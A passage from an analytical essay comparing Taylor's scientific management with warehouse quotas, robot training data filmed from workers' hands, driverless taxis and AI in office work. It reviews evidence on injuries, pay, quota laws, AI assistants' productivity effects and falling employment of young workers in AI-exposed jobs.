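There is little independent evidence of how much the targets and rankings raise output. The largest reported increases come from warehouses with robots, where people no longer walk to the shelves. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes online posts in which workers at these sites reported pick rates two to three times as high as at older ones. Much of any such increase probably comes from the layout and machinery, as with Ford's magnetos.

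There is better evidence on injuries. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouse robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, kept people off work. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and the effects of repetitive movement, and they rose especially at busy times such as the winter holidays.

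This pattern makes sense if robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks and leave people to repeat a few movements quickly. However, Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the pattern.

The change in injuries also looks different when measured per item rather than per worker. If a picker handles twice as many items and has 77 per cent more minor injuries, he has about 11 per cent fewer for each item (1.77 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89). Amazon could truthfully report fewer minor injuries per item even though its pickers were getting hurt more often.

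Amazon has studied how the speed of work affects injuries. Early in the pandemic, its injury rate fell 40 per cent below the 2019 level, and it set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It found more injuries where people worked faster, and in some buildings a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Amazon had suspended these warnings in March 2020 and offered unlimited unpaid leave. The team attributed part of the fall in injuries to these changes and wanted to continue the suspension, but Amazon's leaders refused.

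So much changed in the spring of 2020 that a statistical model can't fully separate the causes. Workers with unlimited leave might also have stayed at home with a sore back instead of reporting it. A later trial at one warehouse in Washington is easier to interpret. When pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Average output first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than before. The trial lasted about three months, and the committee found no sign that Amazon made it permanent, although the company says it has introduced some job rotation.

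A second internal team reviewed Project Soteria and reached the opposite conclusion about speed. It found that people who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at little more than half the rate of people who averaged 100, and suggested that slower workers had more "frailty". The team acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of the slower workers may have been slow because they were already hurt.

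Both teams could be right. Suppose the fast workers have 4 injuries per 100 people a year and the slow ones have 8. The company then raises everyone's target, and both rates rise by a quarter, to 5 and 10. The fast workers still have half the injury rate of the slow ones, but the higher target has hurt more people in both groups. Taylor's figures for his strongest pig-iron handlers had a similar flaw.

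The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* describes another internal study, Project Elderwand, which estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk to their lower back increased. If each pick counts as one movement, a picker who handles 300 items an hour for nine hours exceeds that limit by 39 per cent. Amazon never enforced the limit. According to Carrier Management (2024), the company says a pilot showed that the study team's proposed remedy was "ineffective".

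Amazon rejects the Senate report as an attempt to twist information to support a false story. The committee calculated that Amazon recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, while Amazon prefers a comparison with the largest warehouses. Size may well affect safety, but Amazon runs many of the largest warehouses, so the average for that group partly reflects its own record.

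### Pay and turnover

According to APM Research Lab, American warehouse workers earned an average of $22.48 an hour in the early 2020s, and annual staff turnover was 59 per cent in 2020 and 49 per cent in 2021. These figures cover the whole industry and don't show whether fast work made people leave.

A worker on an hourly wage without a bonus gets no direct share of the gain when output rises. If an Amazon picker on $22.48 an hour goes from 150 items an hour to 300, the labour cost of an item falls from 15 cents to 7.5 cents and his pay stays the same. Taylor's pig-iron handler received 22 per cent of the value of his extra output. The picker may still gain indirectly if Amazon has to raise wages to attract staff, or as a customer if prices fall.

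### Laws on quotas and algorithms

In 1915 Congress banned stopwatch studies of workers at army and navy plants. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, is milder. It lets large warehouses set quotas but, as Shouse Law explains, bars quotas that interfere with meal and rest breaks. Employers must also tell workers in writing how many tasks they must perform in an hour and what discipline they face if they fall short. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

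Insurance Journal (2024) reported that in June 2024 California's labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, cited Amazon for $5,901,700 over quotas at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* reports more than 59,000 violations, or about $100 for each. Amazon appealed, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that García-Brower's office had also sent letters about possible violations to hundreds of other companies and inspected those that failed to respond or comply.

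The main issue in the dispute was the ranking of workers against one another. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas, while García-Brower said its "peer-to-peer" system was exactly what the law was meant to prevent. She has the better argument on the law's purpose. A worker judged against her colleagues' pace that week can't know in advance how fast she has to go, so she knows less about what is expected of her than a man with one of Taylor's instruction cards did. But an employer could obey the disclosure rule by announcing a very high quota, and the law would then protect little more than her breaks.

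The European Union has gone further for a different group of workers, those who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million. The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, measure or discipline work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also presumes that they are employees, though a platform can try to rebut this.

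Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied on time"). In most of the other countries, couriers can't use the new rights against a platform until there is a national law. The directive gives none of these rights to an ordinary warehouse employee, even if software times her just as closely.

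### Moving the shelves to the worker

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study based on two years of research among Amazon's warehouse workers, reports that the company deployed more than 520,000 robotic drive units over a decade. A drive unit is a low, wheeled robot that carries a tall set of shelves to a picker. Engineers could build it without studying how pickers walked, because it removed the need to walk, much as Ford's engineers had done by moving the chassis past the assemblers.

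The picker still had to find an item in a crowded bin, grip it and lift it out. Amazon had measured this work very closely, but its scanners recorded when an item moved, not what the worker's hand did, so the measurements were of little use to a robot's designer. The Senate committee found that Amazon had planned to automate its warehouses by 2025, yet people still do much of the picking and packing. Kowalski's *Unfulfilled* (2025) also links robots that work alongside people in warehouses with the persistence of tough jobs.

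Amazon has so far added robots without reducing its total employment. The company had fewer than 100,000 employees at the end of 2012 and about 1.5 million ten years later. These figures include office staff, and orders grew enormously, so they do not show how many people Amazon would have hired without robots. If robots doubled each picker's output, the company would need half as many pickers for the same number of orders.

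Industrial robots work mostly in factories, and studies of their effects on jobs and wages give mixed results. According to the summary in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), employment and wages fell in the parts of the United States most exposed to robots. In Germany, new jobs in business services made up for the factory jobs lost in the same areas.

### Filming hands to train robots

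To automate the picker's remaining work, robot makers need to know how people use their hands. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sells herself to robots") (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory where almost all the workers now wear a small camera on their heads. They sew as before and earn an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour. Data companies clean and label videos from such cameras and sell them to robot makers, who use them to train the software that controls a robot's movements.

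These recordings have multiplied in about a year:

| Company | Scale of recording |
|---|---|
| JD.com (Chinese retailer) | Plans 10 million hours in two years, with up to 600,000 people |
| Figure (American robot maker) | 37.5 million clips uploaded by October 2026 |
| Memories.ai (American data company) | Over 1 million hours in its first month, with a target of 10 million by March 2027 |
| Nvidia (American chip maker) | More than 400,000 hours used to train one robot model |

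JD.com's plan needs only about 17 hours from each person if all 600,000 take part. The Memories.ai figures come from Shao (2026), *In the Race for Robot Training Data*.

Frank Gilbreth also filmed workers' hands, but he wanted to find the one best way to do a job and teach it to everyone, while robot makers want variety. The head of Memories.ai told Shao that footage of two people making coffee in different kitchens is useful even though the task is the same. A model trained on many versions of a task is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Nobody has to write out a method, and the worker doesn't have to be able to explain what she does.

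The job still gets broken down to some extent. Memories.ai uses software to label the actions in each video, so a customer can search for an action without watching hours of film. The labels resemble Gilbreth's therbligs, such as "grasp", but they are descriptions of what a worker did, not instructions for doing it.

The method solves only part of the problem of tacit knowledge. A video doesn't record how hard a hand presses, and a robot's hand has a different shape from a person's. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that young men at Objectways, an Indian data company, therefore hold claws like a robot's and screw bottle tops on and off about 100 times. Other developers combine videos with recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

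With the human video recordings, Nvidia's robot model got 70 per cent of the way through a set of 72 tasks on average, up from 50 per cent without them. This is a large improvement, but a packing line can't use a robot that often stops before closing the box.

Workers receive a small share of what the recordings sell for. 易 gives a price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the sewing worker's 10 yuan is between 3 and 10 per cent of it, though the seller also has to pay for cleaning and labelling. Mifeng, another Chinese data company, pays a base rate of 20 yuan for each usable hour but charges 19 to 39 yuan a day for equipment rental. A worker who records for eight hours in a day and has half of it accepted keeps between 41 and 61 yuan, or roughly 5 to 8 yuan for each hour of recording.

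Some workers don't know what the recordings are for. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India, for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her that it was helping to train robots. The car workers at NUMMI shared their methods after the company had promised to avoid lay-offs, but Kirubakaran could hardly have asked for such a promise before she knew how the recordings were being used.

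A robot may not replace her soon. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for $20,000, which is more than eighteen years of her pay. Even if it did the work of three shifts, it would take about six years to earn back its price, not counting electricity and repairs. An American warehouse worker on $22.48 an hour earns $20,000 in about 22 weeks. If such a robot could do both jobs, employers would have far more reason to buy it in the United States, so films of Indian workers may lead to job losses there first.

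### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis did not depend on anyone first simplifying the driver's job. Ride-hailing apps had taken over finding passengers, setting fares and suggesting routes, but no engineer had given drivers a standard series of movements for turning left across traffic. David Autor and his co-authors had classed driving as non-routine work. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

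Its engineers divided the problem into parts that suited a computer. The car combines readings from cameras, radar and lasers to locate nearby objects, predicts how they will move, and chooses a path. Much of this software learns from recorded examples. The company made the job easier by starting in places it had mapped in detail. People still clean and charge the cars, and remote staff give guidance when the software can't determine what to do.

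Amazon could save labour by automating only the walking, because each picker then handled more items. Taxi companies, by contrast, had a strong financial reason to automate all of the driving at once. A taxi that drives itself for nine-tenths of a journey still needs a driver for the whole of it, so the company saves almost nothing on wages until the car can drive the last tenth too.

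## Is AI in white-collar work following the same path?

Unlike a taxi company, an office can save time by automating only part of a job. An insurance claims clerk reads letters, looks up policies, decides what to pay and writes replies. Her employer can give some of these tasks to an AI system while she does the rest.

### Three ways to automate a claim

The employer can have a programmer split the work on the claim into a fixed sequence of steps. A language model picks the policy number out of the letter, an ordinary program looks up the cover, the model drafts a reply, and the clerk approves it. This method is the closest of those now in use to Taylor's, because the programmer sets the order and content of the steps in advance, as the planning office did on an instruction card. But the programmer can describe each step much more vaguely, for example by telling the model to summarise a complaint,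 a task for which nobody could write explicit rules.

A manager can train an AI system on records of skilled clerks at work. Taylor also began by studying skilled workers, but he then had to write down a method, which isn't needed to train the AI.

A manager can also give an AI system a goal, such as settling a claim within the company's rules, and access to the files and payment software. Developers call a system an agent if it chooses its own steps and operates other programs. Handing over a goal is rather like the inside contracting that Taylor disliked, in which the employer agreed a price with a workman and left the method to him.

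| Method | Who chooses the steps | What the employer must supply | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | A programmer | A breakdown of the job | The instruction card |
| Training on records | Nobody writes them down | Records of skilled workers | Recording a machinist on tape |
| Handing over a goal | The AI system | A goal, and a way to check the result | The inside contractor |

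Many products mix these methods. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes writes whole blocks of code by itself and sometimes only makes suggestions while a programmer types.

Breaking down a task can help even when an AI system could choose the steps itself. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI system. For the first brief, about half used an interface that prompted them to state their goals and divide up the task before the system wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the others, and did so again for the second brief, when everyone used the plain interface. But they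 found the first brief more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. Unlike a labourer given an instruction card, they divided up the task themselves, with suggestions from the software.

### Recording office workers

To train a system on skilled clerks' work, an employer needs records of it, and many offices already collect some. Qin and Cheon describe keystroke tracking and screen monitoring as the clerical version of what Edwards called technical control. Software companies such as UiPath sell "task mining" programs, which record employees' clicks and keystrokes and look for often-repeated sequences that a programmer can then automate. This is close to Taylor's procedure, except that software does most of the observing.

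In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers as people do, and said it would not use the recordings to judge anyone's performance. But the recordings also show how long an employee takes to do a task, so employees have to trust Meta to keep its word.

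The recordings leave out much of what an agent would need to know. A video may show that a clerk opened an old file before refusing a claim, but not what she was looking for or what would have changed her mind. She may also hide her best shortcuts while the software is running, as the lathe hands at Midvale hid how fast they could work. An employer who wants good examples therefore has some reason to promise workers, as NUMMI promised its car workers, that they won't lose their jobs by sharing their methods.

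ADP, an American payroll company, is trying to estimate what each task is worth. *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company's researchers extract tasks from millions of job advertisements, match them to a government catalogue, and use payroll records to put a wage on each. Babbage made a similar calculation for pin-making, but he knew what each worker earned for each process. ADP has to infer the wage for a task from what employers pay for whole jobs, and an advertisement may not accurately describe what the person hired does.

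Richardson, ADP's chief economist, wants the project to help companies and workers adapt to AI. Employers could also use the results to find the hours of routine work they are paying professional wages for.

### Copying the best support workers

In the best-known study of AI in an office, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by text chat at a large software company. The company introduced an assistant built on an early language model and trained on past chats, including those of its best performers. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

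Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare those who had it with similar workers who didn't have it yet. They found that it raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The newest and least skilled workers improved by about 30 per cent. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

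Taylor's five steps also involved collecting the best workers' methods and teaching them to the rest. The economists found from the chats that less skilled workers had begun to write more like the best ones. Some of the improvement lasted when the assistant was out of order, which suggests that people had learned from it. This counts against the fear that such a tool must reduce skill. An important difference from Taylor's system is that the workers remained free to reject the assistant's suggestions.

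The best workers had less to gain from the assistant. Suppose a beginner solves 1.5 problems an hour and an expert solves 3. If the assistant raises the beginner's output by 30 per cent and leaves the expert's unchanged, the beginner goes from half the expert's output to almost two-thirds (1.95 ÷ 3), and the company has less reason to pay extra for experience. The experts' chats had also helped to train the assistant, and the company did not pay them for this.

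The comparison is fairly convincing, because the same workers improved soon after they got the assistant. But support chats suit this kind of system because they are short, a company has millions of them, and the company can usually tell whether the customer's problem was solved. The system was also far weaker than those that companies use in 2026.

### From faster tasks to faster jobs

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, tested an AI assistant on more varied office work. The experiment covered 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies. Workers were chosen at random to get the assistant in their email, meeting and writing programs. In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used the assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email. Kewenig and colleagues note, however, that the experiment found no detectable change in the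 mix of tasks people did.

Two hours is 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. A worker can answer her email faster without asking anyone, but she can't cancel a meeting that her colleagues need or hand half her job to another department. Only managers can make those changes, and they may be as slow as the factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts.

Even a very large saving on some tasks makes a smaller difference to a whole job. If AI affects a share s of the working time and removes a fraction r of that time, then:

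time left = 1 − s × r

output per hour = 1 ÷ (1 − s × r)

Suppose AI removes 85 per cent of the time on half of a job. This is about the average saving that factories of the 1890s made on a block of work. Total time then falls by 42.5 per cent and output per hour rises about 1.7 times. With the same 85 per cent saving, other shares give:

| Share of the job affected | Time left | Output per hour |
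|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 79 per cent | 1.3 times |
| 50 per cent | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 times |
| 80 per cent | 32 per cent | 3.1 times |
| 100 per cent | 15 per cent | 6.7 times |

Someone who tests the AI only on the tasks it does well will measure the gain in the last row. If half of the job still takes as long as before, output can't more than double, even if the AI does the other half instantly.

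The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work and redoing what it gets wrong. This omission matters most for agents that take on whole tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, of the research tasks its staff gave agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

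Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. She would spend this long on average:

| Time to check the result | At March's success rate | At October's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 h 49 min | 2 h 7 min |
| 1 hour | 3 h 19 min | 2 h 37 min |

If checking takes an hour, the agent slowed her down in March but saved her 13 per cent of her time in October. If checking takes half an hour, the saving rose from 6 per cent to 29 per cent. An employer who gave up on agents after trying them in the spring would have been wrong about them by the autumn. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a failed attempt may still contain something useful.

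Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less, but another employer would have to weigh that cost against the hours saved, as Taylor's clients had to weigh the cost of a planning office.

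In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from the previous survey. This is weak evidence about productivity, because the figure doesn't show how large the effects were, managers may not know how much of their profit is due to AI, and competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers. Still, one would expect this result if many employees were saving a few hours a week in jobs that had otherwise not changed.

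Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study by Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller, who compared the wording of patents since 1850 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. From 1910 onwards, employment generally grew more slowly in occupations where new technology matched many of the tasks. It tended to grow faster where technology matched only a few, because workers could put more time into their other tasks. An earlier study by Seegmiller and his collaborators found the same pattern for AI between 2014 and 2023.

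The measure is rough, because a patent can resemble a task without leading to a machine that does it. But the finding makes sense. A worker who saves time on a quarter of her job can spend it on the rest. If her whole job speeds up, she has less to do unless customers want much more of her work. The researchers' model projects that over the next five to ten years AI will reduce demand for white-collar work relative to manual work, reversing the pattern of most of the twentieth century.

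### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence on employment comes from ADP's payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could in principle take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

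Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations.

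The 19 per cent is a gap between employment in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. If a graduate becomes a nurse instead of a programmer, employment is lower in the more exposed group and higher in the less exposed group, so the gap widens even though she has a job. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 per cent. Across all ages in the sample, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations.

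Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the rate at which young people left jobs exposed to AI fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to separate occupations in which people mostly had the AI do tasks for them from those in which they mostly worked with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not show the same decline in the second.

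The economists themselves give reasons to doubt that AI caused all this. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups roughly halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. If AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at college, this correction removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates were having trouble for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate.

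The gap had also begun to change before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of the pandemic boom could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by late 2022, but it can't easily explain the other 17.

Rising interest rates don't explain the gap well either. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the research, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data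 and still found a link.

National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The ADP sample includes few very small firms, so young people may have found exposed jobs at firms it misses.

Other American studies partly agree. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that AI exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the government's monthly Current Population Survey, employment of young people in exposed jobs fell behind by roughly an eighth,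 after adjusting for changes among older workers. But the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed. The gap opened because employment grew more in other jobs or among older workers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same survey in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The result held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll evidence if graduates are taking other kinds of work, as young women did after telephone exchanges switched to dialling. An unemployment rate doesn't show whether the new jobs pay less.

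Evidence from abroad is also mixed. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found that employment in Norway grew almost equally in the occupations most and least exposed to AI between October 2022 and February 2026.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses data on which Danish firms actually used AI. It compares employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend. Relative to other firms, employment at the adopters had fallen 6 per cent behind trend after two years and 11 per cent by late 2025. The adopters hired fewer people, especially for occupations exposed to AI, and wages did not change. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which employ too few people to affect total national employment.

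The Danish study connects lower hiring to AI more directly than the American ones because it measures adoption instead of inferring it from a job's content. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a manager who already planned to hire less may have been quicker to try AI. The Danish result is also hard to reconcile with the payroll evidence, which comes mostly from larger firms, where the Danish economists found no effect.

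Taken together, the studies make it quite likely that hiring of young Americans has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, and plausible that AI caused part of the fall. They don't establish how large that part is.

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why beginners might lose while experienced workers don't. In their model, junior workers handle ordinary problems and pass the hard ones to experts. If a firm has AI do the juniors' tasks, it still needs people who know the subject well enough to find the errors, so it hires fewer juniors and wants them to know more. If it uses AI to help juniors do their own tasks, it can hire people who know less. The support workers' assistant helped them in this second way, which may be why beginners gained most from it.

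Giving easy tasks to software partly reverses what happened in Babbage's pin workshop, where the employer saved money by giving them to low-paid workers. An employer who uses software instead has less need for low-paid workers, including beginners who would have learned a profession by doing those tasks. The employer saves their wages now, but that employer or another may later have trouble finding experts.

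### Is this Taylorism?

People who describe AI as a new Taylorism usually mean that it increases managers' control. In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026), Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of technology companies, argues that Taylor was bad at improving production but brilliant at selling. In his account, factory owners feared large workforces they couldn't watch, so they paid for the promise of obedient workers even though Taylor's advice damaged their businesses. Doctorow thinks AI companies now appeal to the same fear, which would explain why some bosses insist that employees use AI for everything, even where it costs more and makes the work worse.

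Doctorow overstates Taylor's failure, since Nelson found that Taylor's associates did improve scheduling and remove bottlenecks. The claim that managers may buy a product for control even if it doesn't pay for itself is more plausible. Noble found managers who preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists. McKinsey's figure on profits can't show whether the same is true of AI, because a company might see no extra profit either if it bought AI mainly for control or if it bought AI to save labour and had not yet reorganised its work.

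Lovely makes a related argument in Jacobin, that automation appeals to employers because it weakens workers' bargaining power as well as lowering costs. He cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than a thousand large employers, in which over 40 per cent planned to cut their workforce by 2030 because of automation. But a company that cared only about costs would have given the same answer, so the survey doesn't show that employers also want to weaken workers' bargaining power. The case that an employer wants control over workers is stronger where the employer records every keystroke and uses the results to discipline them.

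Richardson expects AI to have the opposite effect on most jobs. She argues that once AI has taken over scheduling, retrieving information and other routine tasks, the remaining work will require judgement. Employers will tell people what to achieve and leave the method to them, so many kinds of job will resemble knowledge work. On this view, a clerk with an AI agent becomes something like a manager, who sets goals and judges results.

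That could happen, but Richardson's own figures suggest that support workers might miss out. In American professional and business services, administrative and support roles fell from 47.5 per cent of employment in 2020 to 39.5 per cent in 2025, while technical and scientific roles grew. The average job in the sector became more like knowledge work partly because support jobs made up a smaller share of employment. A support worker gains autonomy only if she gets one of the new jobs or her employer redesigns her old one.

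Employers can also automate the interesting tasks and leave people with the rest. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that a well-designed job should include preparing, planning, carrying out and checking a piece of work, and warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. A clerk who approves an AI agent's decisions all day only does the checking. Her employer can require 60 approvals an hour and time her as easily as Taylor's foreman timed the women inspecting steel balls for bicycle bearings.

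Qin and Cheon draw on Braverman's critique of managerial control to make a similar proposal for systems that reunite planning with carrying out the work. Some of Taylorism's critics therefore want the same kind of job that Richardson predicts, but they disagree with her about whether employers will provide it without pressure from workers.

Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, suggest that both sides could be right at different times. In their theory, companies first use AI for routine tasks and then centralise decisions around it, which reduces workers' autonomy. Later, some companies keep decisions at the top, while others use AI to help local staff make them. The sequence is plausible, but the paper has no new data to test it, and the theory would be hard to disprove because it allows for either outcome.

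In all these positions, people still plan the work, and the disagreement is over which people. An AI agent that can choose its own method makes that shared assumption doubtful. Taylor moved planning from the machinist to the planning office, whose route clerks and instruction card clerks were also office workers. Employers who give an agent a goal can take planning away from both. They may not gain the knowledge that Braverman expected managers to monopolise, because they may never learn how the agent decides what to do. They also don't need to time an agent's movements or pay it a bonus for following instructions.

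How far this goes depends largely on how firms check AI's work. Xu and colleagues assume that AI systems will keep making convincing errors, so a firm must keep people who know enough to catch them. For some office work, automated checks may cost less. A program can run thousands of tests on a piece of software, and a second AI system can compare every figure in a report with its source. If such checks became reliable enough, a firm would need far fewer experts than in Xu and colleagues' model.

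An insurance claim is harder, because people may disagree about what a fair settlement is. Before employers can hand that decision to an AI agent, they have to say what the task is, which is the question Drucker asked about knowledge work. If they tell the agent only to settle claims quickly, they repeat the mistake of the call centres that rewarded short calls.
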